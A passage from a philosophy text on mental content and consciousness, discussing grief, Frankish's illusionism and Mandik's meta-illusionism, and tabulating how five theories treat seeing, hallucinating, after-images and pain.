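In each case Anna is suffering, and a doctor who tells her that nothing is wrong with her ankle hasn't shown that she isn't. The cases differ in whether there is a single right answer about what her suffering is *of*, and in whether the suffering can be mistaken.

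Grief depends on content much more directly. If Anna learns that the friend she is grieving for is alive, her grief will probably give way to relief, because it depended on a false belief. On Egan's view, "She is grieving for her friend" still identifies what caused her tears and what would stop them. Rosenberg has to say that nothing in her brain is about the friend, and he must then explain why the news helps.

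### Does illusionism need real content?

Some philosophers deny phenomenal character instead of content. Frankish (2016) argues in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* that experiences don't have the felt qualities they seem to have. When someone appears to bend spoons by thought alone, we can look for the trick instead of revising physics, and Frankish recommends the same approach to consciousness. On his view, Anna's experience of a tomato has complicated physical properties, which he calls *quasi-phenomenal*, and introspection misrepresents them as a simple quality of redness.

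This seems to commit illusionists to content:

1. If illusionism is true, people misrepresent their experiences as having phenomenal character.
2. A state can misrepresent something only if it has content.
3. So if illusionism is true, some mental states have content.

An illusionist therefore can't agree with Rosenberg that nothing in anyone's head is about anything. It is also hard to explain on the naturalistic theories how an introspective state could represent phenomenal redness, which no experience has ever had if illusionists are right. The state covaries with a quasi-phenomenal property instead, so a simple covariance theory implies that it accurately represents that property and there is no illusion. Teleosemantics has a similar problem, since selection can't have favoured a response to phenomenal redness if there has never been any.

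Frankish says that illusionists must explain the content in broadly functional terms, but he leaves open how. The illusion might consist in *judgements*. *The Realist Dilemma* (Beghetto, 2024) describes illusionism this way, as the claim that we are deluded into *believing* that experiences have special properties. The content of the belief could come from its role in reasoning. For example, Anna takes her experience to have a simple, private quality that no brain scan could reveal, and nothing fits this description. Dennett, the best-known illusionist, could add that people have these beliefs because attributing them makes the best sense of what people say.

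Introspection may instead work more like perception, producing inner representations of experiences. This would help explain why the illusion is so vivid and why, like a visual illusion, it persists when someone accepts the theory. But such a representation would have to represent a quality that nothing has ever had, without relying on beliefs to describe it. The same difficulty arises if vision misrepresents the *tomato* as having a phenomenal colour in addition to its physical one.

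An illusionist could instead try to manage with less content. In an exchange called *Phenomenal Consciousness*, Frankish says that qualities are real only as intentional objects, as ghosts are, because people have beliefs about them. He also thinks that everyday talk about what an experience is like indicates how strongly the things we perceive affect us. A follower of Egan could go further and treat "Anna represents her experience as having phenomenal character" as a gloss on what she is disposed to say and do. But then "Anna is under an illusion" is partly a gloss too, and it would be odd if the central claim of a theory of consciousness depended on a describer's purposes.

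The position in Mandik's *Meta-Illusionism & Qualia Quietism* (2016) requires the least content. Mandik denies both that there are phenomenal properties and that anyone is under the illusion that there are, because he doubts that "phenomenal" has a clear enough meaning for anything to *seem* phenomenal. This avoids the argument above, but he still has to explain why so many people insist that their experiences have a quality that physics leaves out.

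The judgement version is the safest choice, because it requires only that people have beliefs, which most deflationists and interpretivists allow in some form. It is hardest to accept when Anna is in pain. Georges Rey separates the everyday concept of pain, which concerns what pains respond to and what they make people do, from the idea of an inner quality behind them. Illusionists accept pain in the everyday sense and deny only the inner quality, but many people will feel that this quality is what makes pain bad.

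### Four cases

The table compares what the main views imply about Anna's experience. Naive realism is a theory of perception, so it doesn't by itself imply a particular view of pain. The last row covers eliminativism about all mental content, a view compatible with accepting that pains hurt.

| View | Seeing a tomato | Hallucinating a tomato | A red after-image | A pain in the ankle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
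| Representationalism | Her experience accurately represents something red and round | Her experience has the same content but is inaccurate | She represents a red patch that isn't there | She represents damage or disorder in the ankle |
| Phenomenal intentionality | What the experience is like makes it present something red and round | It presents the same thing, and nothing there fits it | What it is like makes it present a red patch | What the pain feels like makes it present something wrong in the ankle |
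| Naive realism | The tomato is part of her experience | No tomato is part of it, though she can't tell this by introspection | She perceives nothing red, so the case needs a separate account | It needs a separate account, unless feeling pain is a way of perceiving the ankle |
| External sortalism | She has the type of experience that tomatoes normally cause, and a tomato is causing it | She has the same type of experience with a different cause | She has roughly the type of experience that red patches normally cause | She has the type of experience that ankle injuries normally cause, and "damage" is a gloss |
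| Eliminativism | Her brain responds to the tomato, but no state of it is about the tomato | Her brain responds as it does to tomatoes, and nothing in it is true or false | Her visual system is still reacting to an earlier light, and its state isn't about a patch | Her body reacts in a way that protects the ankle, and no state of her is about the ankle |
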